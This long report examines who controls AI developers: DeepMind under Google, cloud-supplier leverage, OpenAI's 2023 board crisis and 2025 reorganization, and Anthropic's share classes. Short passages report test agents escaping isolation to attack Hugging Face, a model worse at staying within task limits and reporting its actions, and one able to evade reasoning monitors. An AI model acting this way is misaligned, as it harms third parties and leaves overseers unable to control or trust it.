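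### Google's promises to DeepMind

DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control after selling their whole company. Google bought the London AI laboratory in 2014, reportedly for between $400 million and $650 million. As conditions of the sale, the founders asked for an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology.

In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* described an agreement that would give the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. On paper, this was far more power than a minority investor's veto. But Google never published the names of the board's members. The board reportedly met in 2015 at SpaceX, with Musk among those present, and then stopped meeting.

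DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. One proposal would have used a legal structure common among nonprofits. The reasoning was that no single company should control powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had told staff the month before. Senior Google executives would instead oversee the ethics of DeepMind's AI work through an internal council.

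DeepMind had little bargaining power because Google owned all of it and covered its losses. Google had recently written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. A contract between a parent company and its subsidiary is also hard to enforce when the parent appoints the subsidiary's directors. Nobody outside Google had a clear right to sue over the ethics board, whereas Vale could sue if Tarn ignored its veto.

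Google gave DeepMind money and considerable freedom in research for years, and in 2023 it put Hassabis in charge of its combined AI laboratories, which probably increased his influence. But he has that influence because Google's leaders trust him, and they could take it away.

### Do suppliers have more leverage than shareholders?

An AI developer can't ignore the company that runs its models, though it can often ignore a shareholder with 14 percent of its stock and no vote. The FTC's staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, using internal documents from September 2024 or earlier. Much of the published report is blacked out, and the staff drew no conclusion about whether anyone broke the law.

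The staff found that the developers had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic's 2023 agreement with Amazon reportedly required it to spend $4 billion over five years. One cloud company noted that it risked little because it could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

Switching cloud suppliers was hard because some chips are available from only one cloud company, and developers write software to suit those chips. OpenAI agreed to move its systems to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later.

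The contracts also covered decisions that shareholders almost never vote on. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, which gave the partner influence over the timing of a release, but only enough to avoid getting the model later than the developer's own service. Partners also saw confidential technical and financial information. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could continue the work: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

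Since then, the developers have become less dependent on any one supplier. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to use two gigawatts of Amazon's chips and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but did not sue. Suppliers also depend on their customers. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI, it would endanger $250 billion of orders and the value of its own stake, and would probably break a contract.

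But developers now need so much computing power that they are tied to their suppliers as a group. According to Zinner, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is almost eight times the $117 billion it expected to keep from its share sales in November 2026. Suppliers provide some of the financing. AMD, which makes AI chips, agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and bought half of that when Anthropic listed. Broadcom supplies equipment and offers loans to help pay for it.

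A large supplier probably has more influence than a minority shareholder over what a developer can do next year, especially if the developer can't switch suppliers. There is little public evidence of a supplier using this influence to change a decision about safety. This influence is also cruder than a vote, because a supplier can make a developer's work slower or more expensive but can't choose a new chief executive.

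### Have investors pushed for restraint or speed?

Most of the known terms encourage developers to move quickly. SoftBank's condition pressed OpenAI to adopt a structure that would let it raise more money. AMD's payments depended on installing more chips, and the cloud commitments require a developer to pay for capacity even if it has no model ready to sell.

Microsoft, the investor with the most access to OpenAI, weakened a safety check that it had agreed to. The two companies had a joint safety board to review releases, but in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine in India before the board had reviewed it. When The New York Times reported this in 2024, Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model and then confirmed that it had.

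Investors can have reasons to be careful. A serious accident could destroy the value of their shares, and an investor like Microsoft also has its own customers and reputation to protect. When Bing's chatbot began making strange and hostile remarks in February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations within days. Investors may also urge caution in private, which outsiders are less likely to hear about than a funding deadline.

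A few investors have publicly urged AI developers to slow down. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Anthropic did not pause, and it released its first Claude model that same month.

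## Why was OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive reversed in 2023?

OpenAI's investors had no vote in 2023 on who ran the company. The board made that decision, and it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Altman had no supervoting shares or other controlling stake, so his power must have come from something other than votes.

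### A board that answered to no investor

A nonprofit corporation controlled OpenAI's commercial business. Nonprofits have no shareholders, so investors could not vote out the directors, who chose their own successors. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, the directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose and had no duty to increase profits. Normally only a fellow director or the state attorney general could have sued them for breaching those duties. OpenAI advised investors on its website to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation".

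The board had six members, and the three independent directors held no equity in OpenAI.

| Director | Position | Part in the dismissal | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and board seat | Chief executive again; back on the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chair | Lost the chair and his seat, then resigned | President again, but not a director |
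| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it | Left the board, and OpenAI in May 2024 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Independent; runs the website Quora | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Independent; technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Independent; Georgetown University researcher | Voted for it | Left the board |

Removing Altman took four votes on the six-member board, so the three independent directors needed Sutskever's. Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in October 2025 for a lawsuit against OpenAI that Musk later lost. In the excerpts published as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible until several directors left and most of those remaining were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. If any of the four directors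 who voted for removal had changed their mind, the vote would have tied 3–3 and Altman would have stayed.

### From dismissal to return

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence about Altman's conduct. He sent them a 52-page memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the board's discussions "disappear". On November 16 the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

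OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day, a Friday. The notice said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board and that this had hindered its work, but it gave no examples. It added that Brockman would lose the chair but keep his job. Fortune (2023) reported that he resigned within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed news of three more departures that night, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning, despite his company's large investment. He learned of the dismissal when someone pulled him out of a meeting, according to The Wealth Advisor.

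Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's return with him while looking for alternatives, including a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever said he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it, Toner most of all. Anthropic's leaders sounded excited on a call but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

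Murati, meanwhile, was working to bring Altman back. Her texts with him indicate that she had rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. On Sunday night the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch, and said it stood by its decision. Murati replied "Directionally very bad" when Altman asked her at about 2:30 on Monday morning which way things were going.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. More than 750 employees, nearly everyone at the company, signed a letter to the board threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had written the case for the dismissal, also signed.

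The two sides reached a settlement late on Tuesday, November 21, and Altman returned the next day. He later testified that he had insisted on the old board leaving and on new directors who "would work with me" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. Altman got most of what he wanted, but he and Brockman stayed off the board at first, and he accepted an independent investigation.

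Taylor had exchanged texts with Altman and Nadella that weekend. According to *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*, Musk's lawyer showed these texts at the 2026 trial to question whether the nonprofit's board could really dismiss the company's executives. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and three new directors joined at the same time. One of them, Susan Desmond-Hellmann, had chaired the Facebook committee that approved Mark Zuckerberg's non-voting shares in 2016.

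### What did the directors know?

The directors gave few reasons for the dismissal in 2023 but later explained it more fully under oath. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior", rather than a single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

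McCauley gave similar recorded testimony, reported by The Mendocino Voice. She said that when she joined in 2018, she thought the structure could resist investor pressure, but that it worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. By 2023 the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing that others at OpenAI had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty.

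*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* lists some of the incidents behind these complaints:

- In late 2022 Altman told the directors that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
- He did not tell them about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India.
- Directors were surprised to find that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. He said he gained nothing from it.

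In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Much of the evidence was second-hand. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever repeated her account of why Altman had left an earlier job, which she had heard from a colleague. He did not check it with the colleague. He also did not speak to several other people he named as witnesses, because it "didn't occur" to him. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters.

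One of the memo's claims was that Altman had misled Murati about whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he had never known whether the review took place. But Murati later testified that Altman had been untruthful with her about the need for one, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported that she also said he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite. The directors had talked to Murati before they acted, so they could have asked her for a signed account.

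All of these witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the decision and have good reason to defend it. Sutskever had reason to side with OpenAI, since he valued his stake in the company at about $7 billion in 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. His continued criticism of Altman is therefore more credible, while his criticism of the board deserves a little more caution because it suited OpenAI.

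### Altman's account and the outside review

Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported. He called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" for which the directors had offered little justification, according to Quartz (2026). Nadella, Altman's ally, likewise told the court that he had asked directors for specifics and never got clear answers, and he described the board's conduct as "amateur city", Courthouse News reported.

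The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation for Taylor and Summers. It concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had led to the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the findings, the old board had acted within its authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, though he was too far removed to judge the investigation itself.

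WilmerHale's conclusion and the directors' testimony can be reconciled. Nobody has produced evidence that the four directors dismissed Altman to stop a particular model. But two of the incidents listed above and the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo concerned what Altman told people about safety reviews. Directors who no longer believe the chief executive's reports cannot oversee safety, even if every model released so far has been harmless. McCauley also said the board expected the stakes to get "a lot higher".

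### Would better preparation have saved the decision?

Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He also seriously misjudged OpenAI's employees, expecting them not to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. On this view, the directors lost because they investigated too little, warned nobody and refused to explain themselves.

The directors kept their plan secret before the vote because Altman had to win over only one of the four to survive, and each conversation with an executive might have alerted him. If they had interviewed six executives and each interview carried a 10 percent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak would have been 47 percent. A slower and fairer inquiry might therefore have ended without a dismissal.

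Once the vote was over, secrecy no longer served that purpose. The directors could have prepared a page of documented incidents to publish on Friday. According to Toner's testimony, Murati had told them that she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the decision. A public explanation might have helped her defend it.

Yet the people who best knew the reasons for the dismissal also changed sides. Murati had supplied most of the evidence, and the directors went through their reasons with her again during the weekend. She testified that she supported Altman's return because she thought OpenAI was at risk of falling apart, and Sutskever gave the same explanation. Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt to save the company. Neither said that the case against Altman had proved false.

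The board would therefore have had to explain its decision quickly. An explanation on Friday could have persuaded employees that the board had a serious case, but by Monday many of them probably cared less about whether Altman deserved to be fired than about whether OpenAI would still exist in a month.

### Did money decide it?

OpenAI's employees had an unusually large amount to lose that week. They were waiting to sell some of their shares to outside investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture firm. The sale closed in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, nearly three times the $29 billion of the year before. During the crisis, some investors were pulling out of deals to buy employees' shares and considering writing their own stakes down to zero.

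*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls OpenAI's employees and Microsoft "superstakeholders" because they stood to share in future profits and also supplied things the company could not do without. OpenAI had designed its structure to keep profit-seeking shareholders from controlling the board. But it paid its employees and Microsoft partly in claims on future profits, which gave a profit motive to groups that could shut the company down by leaving. The chapter concludes that AI companies may have protected themselves against the wrong group, though it describes its account of the November events as partly speculation.

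Employees could also act together much more easily than small shareholders usually can. Signing the letter took a minute, and each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign. Microsoft had offered them jobs, so they would still have work if they carried out their threat to resign.

Money better explains how strongly employees reacted than why they sided with Altman. A calm handover to Murati might also have saved the share sale, so employees who cared only about money had no fixed reason to prefer him. Altman became the safer choice once Brockman and senior researchers had quit and the board had replaced Murati with an outsider. Sutskever, who had a great deal of equity, testified that he had not been worried about losing it. Many employees may also have liked Altman or believed in OpenAI's work, and their letter accused the board of undermining the company's mission. Without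 the share sale, fewer might have signed, but it seems very unlikely that most would have sided with four directors who would not explain themselves.

The chapter's larger claim, that such pressures slowly push a company away from its social purpose, fits the aftermath better than the crisis. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had dissolved her team and another that studied how to control very powerful AI. But the shift had begun before the dismissal, as Campbell had watched the company turn from research towards products throughout her years there. Neither side in November 2023 described the dispute as a choice between profit and safety.

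### What if Microsoft had stayed out?

OpenAI ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and Altman had told an interviewer earlier that year that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut off its access. Microsoft never had to make that threat, because it already had a license to OpenAI's technology and its offer of jobs was therefore enough to show employees that they could leave together and continue their work.

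Nadella testified that he was worried about a mass departure and wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft's share price had also fallen on the news, and its customers wanted to know whether their services would continue. Nadella was protecting Microsoft's investment, as his duty to its shareholders required. But besides offering jobs, he also got involved in the negotiations over OpenAI's new board. When D'Angelo was looking for new directors everyone could accept, Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo his proposal would not work.

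Without Microsoft's offer, the board would have had more time. Other AI companies were eager to hire, but they would have taken people in small groups, and none had Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models. Some employees would have waited to see what Shear did. The board might still have lost, since many of the best researchers could have left within weeks, but it could have negotiated without the threat of a nearly unanimous walkout.

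### A board without allies

At Uber and WeWork, the people who forced out a powerful leader had money the company needed. OpenAI's directors had no money to offer or withhold, and few employees knew them. Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and Sutskever saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. He had seldom spoken to Toner or McCauley in 2023 before the discussions about Altman began.

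The directors' best potential ally was Murati, who led research, products and safety and could have told employees on Friday that she had raised many of the concerns herself. Toner complained that Murati was "remarkably passive" and was waiting to see which way the wind would blow, when "she was the wind". That criticism is harsh, because Murati had taken over a company in turmoil with little notice and regarded her earlier complaints as purely about management. But Toner was probably right about Murati's importance. If Murati, as chief technology officer, and the chief scientist had both defended the dismissal in public, employees would have seen a split among their leaders instead of four directors against everyone else.

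This change seems the most likely to have altered the result, and it did not require new laws, new investors or a different share plan. It might still have failed, because Brockman and Pachocki left on the first night and others would have followed. But the board only needed to keep enough people to run the company and reassure customers while it found a permanent chief executive.

The board's lack of allies also connects the other explanations. Better preparation would have helped mainly by allowing the board to win people over before Altman's supporters organized. Because OpenAI depended on its employees and Microsoft, the board needed their support, but it had not tried to persuade either group in advance.

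### Could the directors have refused to give way?

The board kept its legal power throughout. No court or investor overturned the dismissal, and Altman returned only because the directors agreed to reappoint him and then to leave. They could have stayed, kept Shear as chief executive and let the employees quit. Murati texted Altman that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want him in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

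At a meeting with the board after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives argued that the company would be destroyed if Altman stayed away, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and put it even more directly than that. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

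Toner's position has some logic for a nonprofit whose purpose is to make AI benefit humanity, since a charity may close a project that has become harmful, even if the project is valuable. But if OpenAI had closed, most of its researchers would have continued their work at Microsoft, which had the computers, a license to the models and a board that owed its duties to shareholders. The directors could dissolve OpenAI, but that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the technology.

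Investors have reason to see the same events as a narrow escape. Fried and Reiter, whose abstract LexBlog reproduces, object to arrangements that let "self-appointed mission guardians" decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. They know of only one earlier case, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where they think the guardians harmed both investors and their own cause. In this view, four people, three of whom had no stake in the company, nearly destroyed tens of billions of dollars of value over complaints they had not properly checked.

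Even so, the directors' legal power gave them some leverage in the negotiations. Altman could take the staff to Microsoft, but only the board could reinstate him as OpenAI's chief executive. That helps explain why he accepted an investigation, a board that excluded him and a seat for D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss him.

One case can't prove that no board could dismiss the head of an AI company. These directors acted in haste, during a share sale, against a popular leader, at a company that relied on one supplier. They never asked employees to give up a product or a share sale because a model was dangerous. Test results showing a specific danger might have kept more of the staff on the board's side than a general charge of dishonesty did, though such results might have made little difference to anyone who thought Microsoft would build the same model anyway.

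## Who can overrule OpenAI's management now?

The board of OpenAI's commercial company can dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and the nonprofit that controls the company can replace that board. The nonprofit's safety committee can also stop the release of a model. But almost the same people sit on both boards, and the committee depends on Altman's staff for most of its information.

### The 2025 reorganization

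OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025), and OpenAI changed the plan. The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. The commercial company is now a public benefit corporation, and both share the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

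The foundation started with about 26 percent of the company's equity, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft had about 27 percent, and employees and other investors had the rest. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion, according to the Daiwa Institute of Research (2026). If all that money bought new shares, every earlier holder's stake shrank by about a seventh, leaving the foundation with roughly 22 percent and Microsoft with 23 percent. Stokel-Walker still gave the foundation's stake as 26 percent in November 2026, which may not account for the new shares.

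The foundation controls the company through a separate class of stock, Class N, so dilution does not weaken its control. As long as it holds that stock, only the foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. Both states describe the power to appoint as "sole" but not the power to remove, so other shareholders might also be able to remove a director, though the foundation would choose the replacement.

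The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or create most kinds of stock that carry a vote for directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock.

### What did OpenAI promise the attorneys general?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, which gave them power over OpenAI's reorganization. OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), and Delaware's attorney general issued a "statement of no objection" with similar conditions.

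The most unusual condition is that the company's directors may consider only the mission when they make decisions about safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance profit against other interests. Under this condition, they would have to ignore the profit from an early release and ask whether it was good for humanity. They could still approve a risky release, for example because they expected the model to speed up medical research.

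OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who opposed the original plan. A narrow definition would let directors treat many releases as ordinary business.

The agreements also require the Safety and Security Committee to belong to the foundation and to have an effective contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk limits. Part of this power predates the agreements, since OpenAI (2025) had said in February that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. OpenAI must now warn California before materially changing this power, which makes it harder to remove quietly.

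The foundation must also give both states 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N stock. California's attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the proposal. A state that objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court, because the notice requirement doesn't give it a veto.

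| Commitment | Where it is set out | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | Company charter and state agreements | The foundation, by replacing directors; the attorneys general, in court |
| The committee can halt a release | Contract between the foundation and the company, and state agreements | The foundation, under the contract; the attorneys general, in court |
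| The states receive notice of major changes | State agreements | The attorneys general, in court |

Under California's agreement, disputes go to a San Francisco court, and neither side can end the agreement alone. It sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would presumably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Tyler Whitmer, one of the campaign's lawyers, argues in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that the agreements give the states extra ways to hold the company to its mission.

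The attorneys general can act only on what they know, so California's agreement requires senior managers to be available for quarterly meetings and members of one of the foundation's committees to be available twice a year. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission.

### From safety advisers to the committee

Before OpenAI releases a model, its Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release, as Stokel-Walker explains. The committee can overrule that decision.

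OpenAI describes the first two steps in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy. In May 2026 it also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, its official safety document under California's AI law. OpenAI can face penalties for breaking its commitments there, but Not For Private Gain says the document omits some of the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities and applies mostly to models used outside the company. The Preparedness Framework had not been updated since before the reorganization and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release.

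Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested model delays twice and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that the committee's power is real, but the public does not know which models it delayed, why, or for how long. The lack of resistance might mean that managers respect the committee, or that its requests caused them little inconvenience.

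The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had their own staff. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the commercial company was the part that "ensures safety". The committee therefore has to rely on assessments by people who report to Altman. One of the teams that specialized in these assessments was Preparedness, which monitored catastrophic risks. The company dissolved it in August 2026 and gave its work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

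An incident in July 2026 exposed a different weakness. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, in supposedly isolated environments. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on June 27 but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack.

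Stopping a release would not have prevented this, because the models were still inside OpenAI. The committee's authority also covers model development, so it could have demanded stricter isolation or a halt to the tests if it had known. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

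OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28 it confirmed that it would not, after the Wall Street Journal reported the change. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The trouble arose from two internal tests, in which the model did worse than its predecessor at staying within the limits of an assigned task and at reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). A model with both faults might delete files nobody had asked it to touch and then leave the deletion out of its report.

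Capability alone had not stopped OpenAI from releasing a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6.1's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI released it on September 3 with extra safeguards, even though it could sometimes evade the systems that monitor a model's reasoning. But GPT-6 Astra had behaved better than the model before it, while GPT-6.1 behaved worse on these two tests.

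Public accounts do not establish whether management or the committee decided to shelve GPT-6.1. Management seems more likely, because Jain, a manager, presented the decision as the company's own, and because under the process Altman decides before the committee needs to intervene. The committee may still have influenced the decision, since Kolter's testimony shows that its members' questions alone can delay a model.

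If management made the decision, nobody overruled it, and the case would show that OpenAI's managers can put safety ahead of business. They gave up a launch on the eve of the company's developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this but argues that governments should make such decisions, because every AI company has a financial reason to release its best model. The committee would face a harder test if Altman wanted to release a profitable model and the committee's members opposed the release.

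### Mostly the same directors

For most of the first year, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. He can attend all of that board's meetings and gets the information its members regularly receive, but he cannot vote. OpenAI had promised to have at least one more foundation-only director by late October 2026. In July it instead added two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

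In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the safety committee. He led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, and he now attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment appears to meet the promise, although California's text calls for a "current" foundation director, which could mean someone already on the board in 2025. Christiano also advises the American government on AI, but recuses himself from its work on OpenAI and on testing models.

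Christiano is an unusually outspoken director. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He thinks a better-run OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly, and he wants outsiders to judge the company by behavior they can verify.

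A former colleague of Christiano's disagreed in a reply to the LessWrong copy of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*. The colleague said that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including both of them, to behave with low integrity. On this view, a critic who joins the board may become less willing to criticize. Christiano's statement is some evidence against that, but he wrote it before he had taken part in any decision that outsiders could judge.

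Two independent members can strengthen the committee, but they can't control the foundation. If the company released a model that the committee had blocked, the foundation's board would have to enforce the contract or replace the company's directors, and most of the people voting would be those same directors. Sharing directors does help the foundation see the company's plans at first hand. In 2023 the nonprofit's board complained that managers kept it poorly informed.

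The foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate before blocking a release. Not For Private Gain estimates that its stake in OpenAI is worth close to $200 billion, so a blocked release that lowered OpenAI's value by 10 percent would cost it about $20 billion. In March 2026 the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, so the loss would equal about twenty years of spending at that minimum. The legal duty to ignore shareholders' profits in safety decisions does not remove this temptation, particularly for directors who believe the foundation's grants do a lot of good.

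### Is the foundation's control real?

Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. But she doubts the independence of directors who serve on both boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She also points out that outsiders can't easily tell how well OpenAI is governed, because it isn't required to publish much.

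Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony about the two delays weakens that claim, though a delay is a much smaller step than dismissing a chief executive or cancelling a model.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal but still objected to the reorganization itself. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* defends the new structure as the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. OpenAI's overseers formally have much more power than outsiders at Meta or SpaceX, where nobody can remove the founder against his will. But the foundation has not yet had to use its greatest power, replacing the company's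 directors, to stop management from doing something it wanted to do.

### Musk's lawsuit and a stock market listing

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. He lost, so the suit did not undo the reorganization. Not For Private Gain reported in September that the foundation still held its Class N stock and that the company had not amended its charter. The attorneys general kept their rights when they accepted the reorganization, so Musk's defeat should not prevent them from bringing their own cases. The suit helped oversight mainly through sworn testimony from Kolter, Taylor and others, which revealed more about the committee's work than OpenAI had published.

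OpenAI has reportedly been planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. In September, Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm that the foundation's power over directors and the committee's contract would survive the listing. Existing agreements already limit the voting terms OpenAI could offer. It could sell public shares that carry no vote for directors, which would leave the foundation's control intact. Giving new investors such a vote would normally require the foundation's written approval, and the states would get 21 days' notice of any charter amendment that ended the foundation's sole right to appoint directors.

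If OpenAI went public, investors could also sue with a smaller shareholding over how directors balance profit against the company's purpose. That should not help an investor who objects to a profitable model being blocked, because OpenAI's charter does not allow shareholders' profits to be considered in safety decisions. An investor who thought the directors had approved a dangerous model to make money might have a better case, but would have less reason to sue.

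## Who controls Anthropic, its founders or its trust?

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters. But the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. No trustee is also a director, so the trust is more separate from Anthropic than the OpenAI Foundation is from OpenAI. The foundation has a committee that can halt a release, though, while the trust has to act through the directors it chooses. The trust also has a weaker hold on one of its four board seats, because Anthropic's employees can end up deciding who fills it.

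### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes while the company was private, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked shareholders in September 2026 to approve a founders' share similar to Palantir's. Anthropic's October registration statement describes five classes of stock. In the table, the "general vote" covers shareholder proposals, the election of three directors and most other matters put to shareholders.

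| Class | Votes | Share of profits | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | The public and the co-founders, among others |
| E | Only on certain limited matters | None | Employees other than the co-founders |
| F | A single share with 50.1% of the general vote | None | A company that the seven co-founders own |
| N | None, unless the law requires one | Same as Class A | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google |
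| T | A single share that elects and removes four directors | None | The Long-Term Benefit Trust |

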